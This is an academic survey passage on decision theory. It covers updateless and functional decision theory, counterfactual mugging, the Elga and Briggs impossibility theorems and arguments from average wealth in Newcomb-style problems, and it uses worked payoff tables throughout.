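### Updateless and functional decision theory

Updateless decision theory began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai imagines an agent that knows its own program and receives an input containing all its memories and observations. The agent asks what would happen in every world it considers possible if its program returned one output rather than another for that input. It never explicitly updates its probabilities. It uses the input to identify which choice it faces, but worlds where that input never occurs keep their original weight.

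Dai's first version chose an output for one input at a time, which causes trouble when several outputs have to fit together. Suppose that two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, each win $10 if they press different buttons. Neither button looks better to copy 1 considered alone, but a plan that sends copy 1 to the left button and copy 2 to the right one wins. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a revised rule, which evaluates every mapping f from inputs to outputs by

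EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where E runs over possible histories of the world and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E if it implements f. The agent finds the best mapping before considering its input, and then looks up the output for the input it received.

In functional decision theory, the agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent computes the same function, so when the agent imagines a different output, it also imagines a different forecast. As in Dai's theory, the agent does not condition on what it observes. It uses an observation only to determine which output to vary, such as the output for "a letter has come". Yudkowsky and Soares published a formula that compares acts, but they prefer a version that compares policies.

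MacDermott and colleagues distinguish whether an agent conditions on its observations from how it supposes that it has a given policy. An updateless evidential agent conditions on the policy. An updateless causal agent intervenes on the policy in a causal graph. A functional agent does the same in a graph that includes logical as well as causal dependence. Dai's theory and functional decision theory are hard to compare because they lack full formal definitions, but MacDermott and colleagues think both are meant to use the same notion of dependence.

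Two more cases help to distinguish the theories. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts in the million if and only if it expects her to leave the $1,000 behind if she sees that both boxes are full. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, she plays against an agent with identical source code. The table gives MacDermott and colleagues' verdicts on these two cases and on Newcomb's problem, along with the verdicts on the letter.

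| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, both full | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Letter about termites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both | Cooperate | Pay |
| Causal | Both | Both | Defect | Refuse |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect | Refuse |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate | Refuse |

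The updateless causal agent defects because its policy does not cause its twin's. A blackmailer can exploit the same lack of a causal link. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who steals an agent's original source code and studies it to decide whether blackmail would work. The agent has time to rewrite itself so that it would refuse, and the researcher knows this. But an updateless causal agent sees no causal path from rewriting itself to what the stolen copy would do, so it leaves itself unchanged and later pays.

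Its verdict in Newcomb's problem also depends on when the predictor gathers information. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal theorist still favours taking both boxes from any later standpoint.

### When a policy is itself news

In the smoking lesion problem, the agent observes nothing before choosing, so evaluating policies instead of acts makes no difference. Suppose smoking is worth $1,000 to her and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. If people with the lesion tend to adopt the policy of smoking, then adopting the policy of refraining is evidence that she doesn't have the lesion. An updateless evidential agent therefore refrains, and gives up $1,000 without reducing her risk of cancer.

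A trader could profit from this without predicting anything, by finding a useless product that people with the lesion are less likely to buy and selling it as a sign of health. Evaluating policies before seeing the evidence removes correlations created by how a predictor selects its victims, but not those created by a common cause.

The tickle defence works for the lesion but not against an infallible letter-writer, while the reverse is true of policy choice. An evidentialist could therefore combine the two. But she would then go back to taking both of Newcomb's boxes, unless the predictor knew something about her choice that she did not.

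MacDermott and colleagues doubt that the smoking lesion problem is well defined, and think updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional theory. Yudkowsky and Soares also call the problem "badly confused". In a population of evidential decision makers who all refrained, smoking would not be correlated with the lesion.

Functional theorists argue that the agent should smoke because the lesion, unlike a predictor, does not model her reasoning. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, the lesion determines whether she likes smoking, and so which of two decision functions controls her. Changing the output of the function for people who like smoking affects what she does only if she has the lesion, and does not change the probability p that she has it. Smoking is therefore better by p × $1,000.

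They call the relation between the predictor and the agent "subjunctive dependence". Two physical systems depend on a function in this sense when both compute it. If one calculator gives 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, a working calculator on the other side of the world will give the same answer, although neither affects the other. Their colours are not linked in this way, even if both calculators happen to be pink.

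Many predictors fall between the clear examples of the calculator and the lesion. Suppose that a gene disposes people to take one box and that the predictor fills the box for anyone who has the gene. If the predictor relies only on a statistical correlation between the gene and the choice, it resembles the lesion. If it works out from the gene how the person will reason, it resembles Newcomb's predictor. A functional agent needs to know which case she is in, because she takes both boxes in the first and one in the second. Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding such dependencies by observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can yet say how an agent would discover them, even in principle.

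Cooper and colleagues try to do without logical dependence by treating predictions as simulations, as Neal does. If the agent thinks she is equally likely to be the real contestant and a simulated one, taking one box has the higher causal value by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. They prove that for a wide class of problems, suitable beliefs of this kind allow a causal decision maker to follow the policy that was best in advance. The proof requires that the agent can randomize and that the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with her probability of choosing each act. If that behaviour jumps, in some cases no reasonable beliefs about being a simulation will work. The theorem guarantees only that causal theory permits the best policy, and the theory may permit worse ones too. Since Cooper and colleagues define the best policy evidentially, someone still has to decide whether a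 lesion counts as depending on the policy.

### Paying in a branch where nothing can be gained

The best-known illustration of a drawback to updateless choice is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). An honest and reliable predictor called Omega tells an agent that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks for the $100. They will never meet again.

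Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. After the toss, paying only loses $100. Evidential and causal decision makers both refuse at that point, though both would have signed a contract before the toss to pay. An updateless agent pays even without such a contract.

A commenter on the post defends paying by imagining that Omega instead says it would have given you $10,000, but it simulated you and found that you would refuse to pay. You would wish you were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when asked. A critic can agree that you would wish this and still deny that it gives you a reason to pay once the coin has landed tails.

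Another defence uses a symmetrical version in which Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would also have paid on the other result. An agent who would pay on either result is certain to gain $9,900. But an evidential decision maker who expects to act the same way on either result will also pay, because her paying is good evidence that she would have paid on the other result. This version therefore gives little support to ignoring observations.

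Omega loses $4,950 on average by dealing with the payer, so it does not exploit her. An impostor could exploit her by telling the same story without ever tossing a coin. If a fraction h of those who might approach her are honest, and she cannot tell them apart from impostors, a policy of paying is worth h × $4,950 − (1 − h) × $100. This is positive when h is above about 2%, so she would pay every impostor even if she thought that 19 out of 20 of those who might approach her were frauds.

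Her choice can also depend on predictors she knows she has not met. A commenter on Nesov's post proposes a rival, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose the agent was initially certain she would meet one of the two, with probability p of meeting No-mega. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so she should pay only if p is below about 33%. This threshold still applies after she meets Omega, because an updateless agent still takes into account the worlds where she would have met No-mega.

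### Savage, Hammond and a missing theorem

Savage's axioms apply more easily to policies than to acts chosen in front of a predictor. In the table of policies for the letter, the presence of termites is causally and probabilistically independent of the owner's policy. Once the letter has come, it is no longer probabilistically independent of her acts. The policy of refusing to pay is better if there are no termites and no worse if there are.

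We can draw a similar table for Newcomb's problem if the contestant adopts her policy before the forecast and the predictor reads that policy. Whether the predictor makes a mistake can then be independent of the policy in both senses, and Savage's formula favours taking one box. But a contestant who first hears of the problem when the boxes are in front of her has not adopted a policy beforehand. Updateless theorists think she should choose as if she had, but none of Savage's axioms requires this.

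Paying Omega doesn't violate the axioms either. By the sure-thing principle, P2, if two plans have the same result on heads, an agent who would rather have $100 than not must prefer the plan that keeps it on tails. But the two plans in Nesov's case have different results on heads, so P2 doesn't require her to refuse. She would most like to receive $10,000 on heads and keep her $100 on tails. Savage's framework counts this combination as an act, but Omega's forecasting makes it unavailable.

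A theorem that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988 is harder for her to accommodate. Hammond considers decision trees, which branch wherever the agent makes a choice or chance intervenes, and have an outcome at the end of each path. He assumes that:

- the agent has a way of choosing in every finite tree that one can build from given states and outcomes, with a positive probability on each chance branch;
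- only the possible outcomes matter to what she chooses;
- in any later part of a tree, she chooses as she would if that part were the whole tree.

Hammond proves that her preferences must then satisfy the independence axiom, which forbids her to reverse her ranking of two gambles when each is mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. If her preferences are also continuous, she maximizes expected utility at every point in the tree.

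An updateless agent rejects the third assumption. After tails, the only choice left in the tree is whether to give up $100. She would keep the money if that choice were the whole tree, but she gives it up when the choice follows Omega's coin toss. She can still maximize expected utility over policies, though she needs some other argument for doing so. She could also reply that Hammond's trees cannot represent Omega, because in them an outcome on the heads branch cannot depend on what she would choose on the tails branch.

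There seems to be no published representation theorem for updateless or functional decision theory. Dai assumed expected utility as a placeholder until someone worked out how to handle uncertainty about mathematics. Infra-Bayesian agents, a later proposal from AI research, also choose whole policies. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's theorem covers functional theory because it leaves open which supposition function an agent uses. Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and later published much of his report, doubts this in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

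Schwarz argues that functional theory violates two of Joyce's conditions on supposition: the new probabilities must be coherent, and the supposed act must have probability one. If the agent's function returns "pay", supposing that it returns "refuse" means supposing a mathematical falsehood. The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false, so her supposed probabilities are incoherent. And if the function did return "refuse", the blackmailer would probably leave her alone. She would then have nothing to refuse, so refusing would not have probability one.

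Replacing acts with policies answers the second objection, because the agent can have a policy of refusing even if nobody ever blackmails her. The first objection is more serious. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory, but this does not provide a supposition function. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who refuses in this situation, which is false but possible. This would restore coherence, but we would again have to ask whether being that kind of person is evidence about a lesion.

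### Schwarz's objections and the replies

Schwarz also thinks the theory gives terrible advice. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and will never face such a demand again. A functional decision maker refuses, because people who refuse rarely receive demands. Schwarz replies that this decision maker has already received one, so "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

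One commenter answers that if the blackmailer is infallible, a functional decision maker never receives the demand, so the situation where she does badly is impossible. Schwarz says he meant a very reliable blackmailer who sometimes makes mistakes. Another reader argues that the person considering the demand may be a hypothetical version of the victim inside the blackmailer's reasoning, where refusing prevents the blackmail. Schwarz is sure he is not hypothetical. Cooper and colleagues use simulations to make the reader's argument more precise, but only for an agent who thinks she might be a simulation herself.

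He is also not persuaded by the argument that functional decision makers end up richer on average, since causal decision makers do better when both face the same demand. He would rather change what agents want than how they choose. An agent too proud to submit to a blackmailer, even at the risk of ruin, will refuse under ordinary causal theory, and blackmailers who know this will avoid such an agent. This is a sensible remedy for threats, but pride would not stop the buyer in the Adversarial Offer from buying, because nobody is threatening the buyer.

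Schwarz's strangest case concerns a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory advised against having children, he would probably never have been born, so if he follows it too, he has children and is miserable. A causal decision theorist in his position has no children and is happier. A commenter objects that the story leads to an infinite regress of fathers who all reasoned the same way. Schwarz answers that the man only needs to think it fairly likely that his father did.

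A defender can compare the man to someone who pays Omega after tails, since both lose by following a policy whose benefit lies elsewhere. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* tries to make such choices less puzzling by describing them as cooperation with one's past self, which it treats as a consideration outside decision theory. That description fits an agent who would have promised Omega the $100 before the toss, but not the son, who had no past self to cooperate with when his father made the choice.

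## What the impossibility results prove

An agent that chooses policies can both take one box and refuse to pay the letter-writer, which is impossible for an agent that compares acts after the letter arrives. Several theorists have proved more general results about which properties a decision rule cannot combine. Each result covers only theories of a certain form, so it sometimes doesn't apply to a theory of another form.

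### From causal independence to two boxes

The simplest result concerns theories that value an act by supposing it. Let P_A be the probabilities that a supposition function produces when the agent supposes that she does A, and let K range over states that she cannot influence. The value of the act is

U(A) = Σ P_A(K) × u(A, K).

Assume that supposing an act never changes the probability of a state outside her influence, so that P_A(K) = P(K) for every A and K. The formula then becomes the causal one. Since taking both boxes is $1,000 better in each state, it is worth $1,000 more, however accurate the predictor is. Kment proves the general version in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. When supposing either of two acts leaves the probabilities of the states unchanged, one act has the higher value if it is never worse than the other and is better in some state with positive probability.

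A theorist who wants to recommend one-boxing must therefore let supposing an act change the probability of a state that the act does not influence. But any such change allows news-managing. Suppose that P_A(K) exceeds P_B(K) by g. Offer the agent a prize worth M if K obtains, and charge her T for doing A instead of B. If g × M exceeds T, she pays to do A, even though A does nothing to bring about K.

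Even a small shift in probability is enough to change her choice. On a compromise theory, supposing that she takes one box might raise the probability that the box is full by only one percentage point. That point is worth $10,000, so she would leave the $1,000 behind. If supposing that she pays the letter-writer raised the probability that her house is sound by the same amount, she would pay him up to $10,000.

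So no theory of this form can both rule out managing the news at all stakes and take one box. The proof does not cover theories that evaluate policies before the letter arrives. It also does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who count the forecast as depending on the agent's decision and so say that a functional agent takes one box without managing the news.

### A sure loss without a forecast

Causal theorists can accept this result, since they want the agent to take both boxes. Arif Ahmed's betting cases are meant to trouble them. In one, the determinist Alice is offered two bets on what the past would cause her to do. In Ahmed's draft *Causal Decision Theory is false*, P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

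| Act | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand (Bet 1) | $10 | −$1 |
| Lower hand (Bet 2) | $1 | −$10 |

A causal decision maker takes Bet 1, because it is better in each column, and is certain to lose $1. A bookmaker can collect that dollar from each causal decision maker who shares Alice's beliefs, as often as they will play, without forecasting anything, because the laws of nature provide the link between choice and outcome that a predictor would otherwise provide.

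Ahmed traces the mistake to the way causal theorists usually understand "if". Suppose Alice will in fact lower her hand. On the usual account, the nearest world in which she raises it has the same past, but a tiny violation of the laws of nature makes her hand go up, and she wins $10. Bet 1 therefore amounts to a bet at 10 to 1 that the laws are about to fail, and she is certain they will not.

A causal theorist can object that the case is just Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where two-boxers also predictably end up poorer. Ahmed answers that many thoughtful people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but everyone he asked about Alice, in seminars and pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causal theorists among them insisted that their theory did not favour Bet 1.

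The same problem can arise without strict determinism. Suppose that some fact Q about the distant past is 80% likely if Alice lowers her hand and 20% likely if she raises it. If she raises it, she wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise. If she lowers it, she wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. Raising her hand is $2 better whether or not Q is true, but on average she loses 20 cents by raising it and gains 20 cents by lowering it.

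### Elga's theorem

Ahmed argued against causal theories one by one, which left open whether a theory not yet invented would do better. In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) settles that question for all "suppositional" theories. These value an act A by the expected utility of the result under P_A, which can be any probability function that gives A probability one. They include evidential theory and the causal theories of Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms, Lewis and Joyce. Elga acknowledges a debt to Ahmed's cases and compares his proof to one Toby Solomon published in 2019.

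The theorem uses two decisions. In both, the agent can raise her hand (A1) or keep it down (A2). Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold without exception. She thinks D is more likely than not, and she is certain that her choice does not influence D or the distant past.

In *Betting on the laws*, an agent endorses the proposition D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down. She gets 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong.

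In *Newcomb on the past*, she has the same acts and probabilities but cares about different things. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, combined with D, entails that she raises her hand. She gets M if H is true, plus T if she keeps her hand down. H being true corresponds to the box being full. Keeping her hand down corresponds to taking both boxes, because it is better by T whether or not H is true.

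Elga proves that the following assumptions are inconsistent.

- Bet: *Betting on the laws* is possible, and the agent should always endorse D in it.
- Two-box: *Newcomb on the past* is possible, and she should always keep her hand down in it.
- Suppositional: Some suppositional theory gives the right verdict in every case of both kinds.

The table shows the probability of each combination of H and D on the supposition of each act.

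| Supposed act | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise hand (A1) | a | b | 0 | c |
| Keep it down (A2) | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros follow from the definition of H. If H and D are both true, she raises her hand. If D is true and H is false, she does not raise it. Each row adds up to one.

Endorsing D is correct with probability a, and denying it is correct with probability d + f. Bet therefore requires

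(1) d + f < a.

In the other decision, raising her hand is worth M(a + b), and keeping it down is worth Md + T, because she gets T whatever else is true. Two-box requires M(a + b) < Md + T, or

a + b − d < T/M.

This has to hold however small T is compared with M, so a + b − d cannot be positive. It follows that

(2) a ≤ d − b.

Together, (1) and (2) give d + f < d − b, so b + f < 0. But b and f are probabilities, so neither can be negative.

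The word "always" in Two-box matters because a theory could pass both tests if we required her to keep her hand down only at Newcomb's stakes, where T/M is one in a thousand. For example, the theory could set a at 0.5004, d at 0.5, and b and f at zero. But she would raise her hand if M were $1,000,000 and T were less than $400, paying for news about 1900.

### The past and the laws

Familiar theories fail in the following example. Suppose an agent thinks that D is 90% likely and that she is equally likely to raise her hand or not. Conditional on D being false, she thinks H is 50% likely. These probabilities do not depend on her act. When the past and the laws together rule out an act, a causal theorist who supposes that act has to decide what to hold fixed.

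| Held fixed | Endorsing D is correct | Denying D is correct | H, if she raises her hand | H, if she does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The past | 45% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| The laws | 90% | 10% | 95% | 5% |

If she holds the past fixed, she passes the Newcomb test but denies D, a theory she considers 90% likely. When she supposes an act that the past and D rule out, she has to suppose that D is false, and this happens often enough to make denying D look better. If she holds the laws fixed, she endorses D but also raises her hand in *Newcomb on the past* unless T is more than 90% of M. In this example, an evidential decision maker gets the same figures as someone who holds the laws fixed.

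Elga's second result is that if D is more than 50% likely, no supposition function can solve this problem by holding the probabilities of both H and D fixed. Solomon had argued that causal theorists should want to hold both fixed, since the agent believes that she influences neither. If she supposes that she raises her hand, D can be true only if H is, so P(D) ≤ P(H). If she supposes that she keeps it down, D can be true only if H is false, so P(D) ≤ 1 − P(H). Adding these gives 2P(D) ≤ 1. With ten possible acts instead of two, the same reasoning would limit P(D) to 10%.

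This shows that the derivation of two-boxing, which compared both acts in every state K, assumed that both acts were possible in each state. Lewis and Skyrms wanted K to describe whatever matters to the decision and lies outside the agent's influence. If K includes the whole past and deterministic laws, it determines what she does, so there is no second act to compare. The derivation is valid for coarser states, such as the box being full, but Elga's result shows that a causal theorist cannot hold fixed everything the agent believes she cannot change and still compare both acts.

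### Which assumption to give up

Someone who rejects Bet can say that the agent has a kind of influence over the laws. Adam Bales has expressed sympathy for this idea if laws are only summaries of what happens. Christopher Hitchcock proposes replacing causal influence with dependence on counterfactuals that keep the past fixed, and on this view which laws hold can depend on the agent's act. But the agent then bets against her own best theory of physics. If she bets against D at even odds in the example above, she loses an average of 80 cents for every dollar she stakes.

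Evidential theorists reject Two-box. Causal theorists can reject it too if they adopt Cian Dorr's account of counterfactuals, on which, if an agent had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past slightly different. Elga suggests that this verdict is tolerable because few people care about the state of the world in 1900 for its own sake. However, Kment shows that a bookmaker can adapt Alice's bet so that it concerns the proposition that yesterday's *actual* state, combined with whatever laws hold, necessitates that she lowers her hand. An agent who holds the laws fixed regards this proposition as independent of her act, so she takes the dominant bet and is certain to lose $1.

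#### Denying that these are decisions

James Joyce argues that if D is true, the agent is not really facing a decision, because one of her apparent options is impossible. He concludes that she should evaluate her acts assuming D is false. Timothy Williamson and Alexander Sandgren similarly argue that no suitable set of dependency hypotheses represents *Betting on the laws*. Elga's second result gives this response some support, since it shows that a cleverer partition will not help.

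Kment tests Joyce's reasoning with an agent who is nearly certain of determinism. Betting on determinism wins her $1,000,000 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. Betting on indeterminism wins her $1 if she is right and loses her $1,000,000 if she is wrong. Ignoring the possibility of determinism would lead her to bet on indeterminism, risking $1,000,000 to win $1. Ahmed objects more generally that a decision theory should apply to the choices people actually face, whatever physicists discover about them. His 80% version is also a problem for Joyce's reasoning, because both of Alice's acts are possible in it.

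#### Excluding what the agent cannot reach

Sandgren and Williamson instead ignore, for each act, any outcome that Alice is certain the act could produce only by breaking the laws of nature, and rescale the remaining probabilities. She can then only lose $1 by raising her hand and only win $1 by lowering it, so she lowers it.

Kment gets around this repair by adding a coin that was tossed yesterday and had a 40% chance of landing heads. Raising her hand is now a bet that P is true or the coin landed heads, and lowering it is a bet that P is true and the coin landed tails. Each bet wins $1 or nothing. The laws allow both results with either act, so the repair excludes nothing, and she raises her hand as before. But people who raise their hand make P false and win only on heads, 40% of the time, while those who lower it win 60% of the time.

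Kment's own rule is to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts that the decision does not affect. This gives the evidential values if the agent is certain that those facts determine her act, and the causal values if she is certain that they do not. If she is unsure, it gives a weighted average of the two.

The rule handles Alice's case and the coin, but it makes the answer to Newcomb's problem depend on whether the agent is certain that the past determines her act. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent thinks the opaque box is 50% likely to be full. If she believes the past gives her act a 99.99% chance, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. Once she is certain that the past determines her act, the values jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the relevant conditional probabilities jump too. Under the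 same rule, a homeowner who is certain of determinism would pay the letter-writer.

It also violates Bet in some cases. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the deterministic law L holds and will make her deny L, a 10% chance that L holds and will make her assert it, and a 30% chance that L is false and she could do either. To evaluate asserting L, she sets aside the first possibility, which leaves a 10/40 chance, or 25%, that L is true. To evaluate denying L, she sets aside the second, which leaves a 30/90 chance, or 33%, that L is false. So she denies L, although she thinks it is 70% likely to be true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection. But in his example L is 70% likely whichever act she chooses, so someone who bets against her at even odds gains 40 cents per dollar on average.

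#### Giving up the suppositional form

Elga's proof assumes that the same supposition function applies to both decisions and that an act's value is an expectation under that function. Wedgwood's benchmark theory avoids the result because it evaluates an act relative to the alternatives within each state, and Elga counts it as consistent with Bet and Two-box. However, Bassett argues in *A critique of benchmark theory* that the theory's constraints on rational choice are either unmotivated or untenable.

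Another way to avoid the result is to let the agent consider impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws both stay the same but she does otherwise. The zeros in Elga's table then need not hold, but this approach requires new foundations for supposition. A simpler idea is to vary the supposition function, holding the laws fixed for bets on the laws and the past fixed for bets on the past. Elga points out that nobody has said how to choose between the functions in general, especially when a decision combines both kinds of bet.

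### Does deliberation make a difference?

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) questions the assumption that the agent has the same probabilities in both of Elga's cases. The agent's confidence in what she will do can change when she learns what the prizes are, and this changes her confidence in what the laws and the past imply. She might therefore begin both cases with the same probabilities but act on different probabilities in each.

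Fusco illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if the forecast was that the woman would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if the forecast was that she would take the bus. If she begins 75% confident that she will stay and that the predictor forecast this, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. As she decides to stay, she becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken. In another problem, a predictor has put $20 in her bank account if the forecast was Hoboken, and she can collect a further $5 by going to Secaucus. She goes, and becomes confident that the forecast was Secaucus. She starts both problems with the same probabilities but ends with different ones.

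If she faced Elga's two decisions at once, their prizes would add up. Keeping her hand down would then dominate only if T were larger than the prize for a correct bet about D. Fusco concludes that causal theorists have no fixed commitment in the combined problem.

The New Jersey cases, however, are easier to reconcile than Elga's, because the woman's starting probabilities already support both choices, whereas no probabilities support both of the verdicts Elga wants. Deliberation also cannot produce the right bet on D if the agent holds the past fixed throughout. Supposing either act then leaves H's probability unchanged, so a + b = d and a can never exceed d + f. If the agent in the 90% example becomes certain that she will raise her hand, she values endorsing D at 0.9 and denying it at 1, because if she kept her hand down, D would be false, either already or as a result of her act. To reach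 Fusco's two verdicts, she must have different probabilities in the two decisions and also hold different things fixed.

In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow responds to such cases by arguing that knowing the consequences of a choice in advance poses no new problem for causal decision theory, and that some of the apparent problems are problems for theories of supposition instead. This fits the betting cases quite well, since the verdicts depend on whether supposing an act changes the past or the laws. But Elga's theorem covers every supposition function that meets Elga's definition, so a causal theory with a better account of supposition can avoid the theorem only by changing that definition or by rejecting Bet or Two-box.

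### Votes by future selves

Ray Briggs reached a different kind of impossibility result in *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010), which compares evidential, causal and benchmark theory. Briggs treats decision rules as voting rules, with the agent's possible future selves as the voters, and argues that no rule can meet two plausible conditions. Unlike Elga's theorem, this result also applies to benchmark theory.

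We can write all three theories in terms of such votes. For each act A, imagine the self who has just done it and has the probabilities P(K | A). This self values any act B at

U_A(B) = Σ P(K | A) × u(B, K).

The evidential value of an act A is U_A(A), which is how well off the self who did A expects to be. The causal value of an act B is the average of U_A(B) over all the selves, weighted by the agent's probability of becoming each one. In benchmark theory, the score of A is U_A(A) minus the average value that the self who did A gives to all the acts.

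One can prove a result in this spirit from two conditions on a rule that ranks acts:

- Unanimity: If every self values A above B, the rule ranks A above B.
- Independence: Only the attitudes of the self who does A and the self who does B affect how the rule ranks A against B.

Gallow's three boxes, without the later chance to switch, provide the counterexample. The table shows what each self thinks the boxes are worth.

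| Self | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| Took B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| Took C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

The selves who took A and B both value B above A. If the self who took C agreed with them, Unanimity would require the rule to rank B above A. By Independence, that self's view makes no difference to this comparison, so the rule must rank B above A anyway. The same reasoning puts C above B, and A above C. A ranking cannot be circular, so no rule meets both conditions. The proof uses only the order of each self's preferences, so measuring their strength does not help.

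Evidential theory satisfies Independence but not Unanimity. In Newcomb's problem, the self who took one box values that option at $990,000 and taking both boxes at $991,000. The self who took both boxes values the same options at $10,000 and $11,000. Both selves prefer taking both boxes, but evidential theory ranks taking one box first. Causal theory satisfies Unanimity but not Independence, because a self who chose some third option can change how the theory ranks A and B if the agent thinks she is likely to become that self.

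Benchmark theory violates Unanimity if the benchmark includes every act. In Wedgwood's three-box example, box A then scores about −$67 and box C scores −$510, although every self values C above A. Wedgwood avoids this result by leaving dominated acts out of the benchmark.

The proof does not apply to a rule that only permits or forbids acts, because such a rule does not have to rank them. The requirement that acts be ratifiable is such a rule, but it permits none of Gallow's boxes. The conflict also disappears if all the selves give the states the same probabilities, because they then agree about every act. Their probabilities match in this way when Eells's tickle defence works.

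The circle can arise only with three or more acts. Newcomb's problem and the termite letter have two each, and in both the selves agree, so unanimity alone requires the contestant to take both boxes and the homeowner to refuse to pay.

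## When a loss to a predictor counts against a decision theory

The impossibility results show that every theory must violate some plausible condition, and theorists disagree about which one matters least. We can also judge a theory by how much money its followers end up with. If they reliably end up with less than followers of another theory, that looks like evidence against theirs. But a predictor can reward or penalize almost anything, so we need to know which losses count against a theory.

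### Who ends up richer

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price gave a careful version of the argument from average wealth in 2012, and Weatherson sets out its steps. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem get more on average than people who take both, and everyone can see this in advance. Taking one box therefore foreseeably does better, so causal decision theory commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow calculates that if the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000.

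Causal theorists accept that one-boxers usually end up richer. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, picture each contestant choosing in a room. One-boxers are nearly always in a room with more than $1,000,000, and two-boxers in a room with $1,000.

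Evidential theorists use a similar excuse. When both boxes are transparent, they take both and end up poorer than someone who sees $1 million in one box and leaves the $1,000 in the other. They reply that this person had different evidence and so faced a different choice. The two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue asks why facing different boxes doesn't also make a comparison unfair.

The two-boxer eventually proposes to compare only the wealth that each choice creates, meaning what the agent gets minus what the other act would have brought. By this measure, two-boxers create $1,000 and one-boxers destroy $1,000. For two acts, this is the same rule Gallow defends elsewhere, but following it can leave people with less money. Suppose envelope Y contains $20, and envelope X contains $100 if a predictor forecast that the agent would take Y, and nothing otherwise. The forecasts are 90% reliable. Someone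 who takes X averages $10, which is $10 less than Y would have brought. Someone who takes Y gets $20, which is $70 less than X would have brought on average. The rule therefore selects X, and its followers average half as much as people who take Y.

Causal theorists cannot always attribute their losses to being offered less money, either. Spencer and Wells describe a white button and a black button, each of which opens a box of the same colour. A predictor has put $100 in the box it did not expect the agent to open. The agent gets an extra $5 for using her right hand, but the predictor is 90% accurate when she uses her right hand and only 50% accurate when she uses her left. Pressing either button with the right hand is always $5 better than pressing the same button with the left, so causal dominance rules out using the left hand. Yet agents who use their right hand average $15 and those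 who use their left average $50, although every agent is offered $105 in total.

Spencer and Wells conclude that causal dominance fails here, but they still favor taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In their view, causal value can guide an agent only if she can know both which act she will choose and that it has the highest causal value. A contestant who expects to take both boxes can meet this condition, but an agent who expects to press the white button cannot, because the money is then probably in the black box.

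### A game that evidential agents lose

Average wealth can also count against evidential theory. In Isaacs and Levinstein's prison case, a prisoner can pay to make a later warning light less informative. The prisoners who pay are tortured just as often as the others and are a dollar or two poorer.

In Weatherson's 2024 example, which does not need memory loss, a demon predicts with near certainty what a chooser will announce after each result of a fair coin toss. The chooser then sees how the coin lands and announces "Up" or "Down". The demon, who has not seen the coin, hears the announcement and guesses heads or tails. The demon wants to guess correctly, and the chooser receives the following payoffs.

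| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

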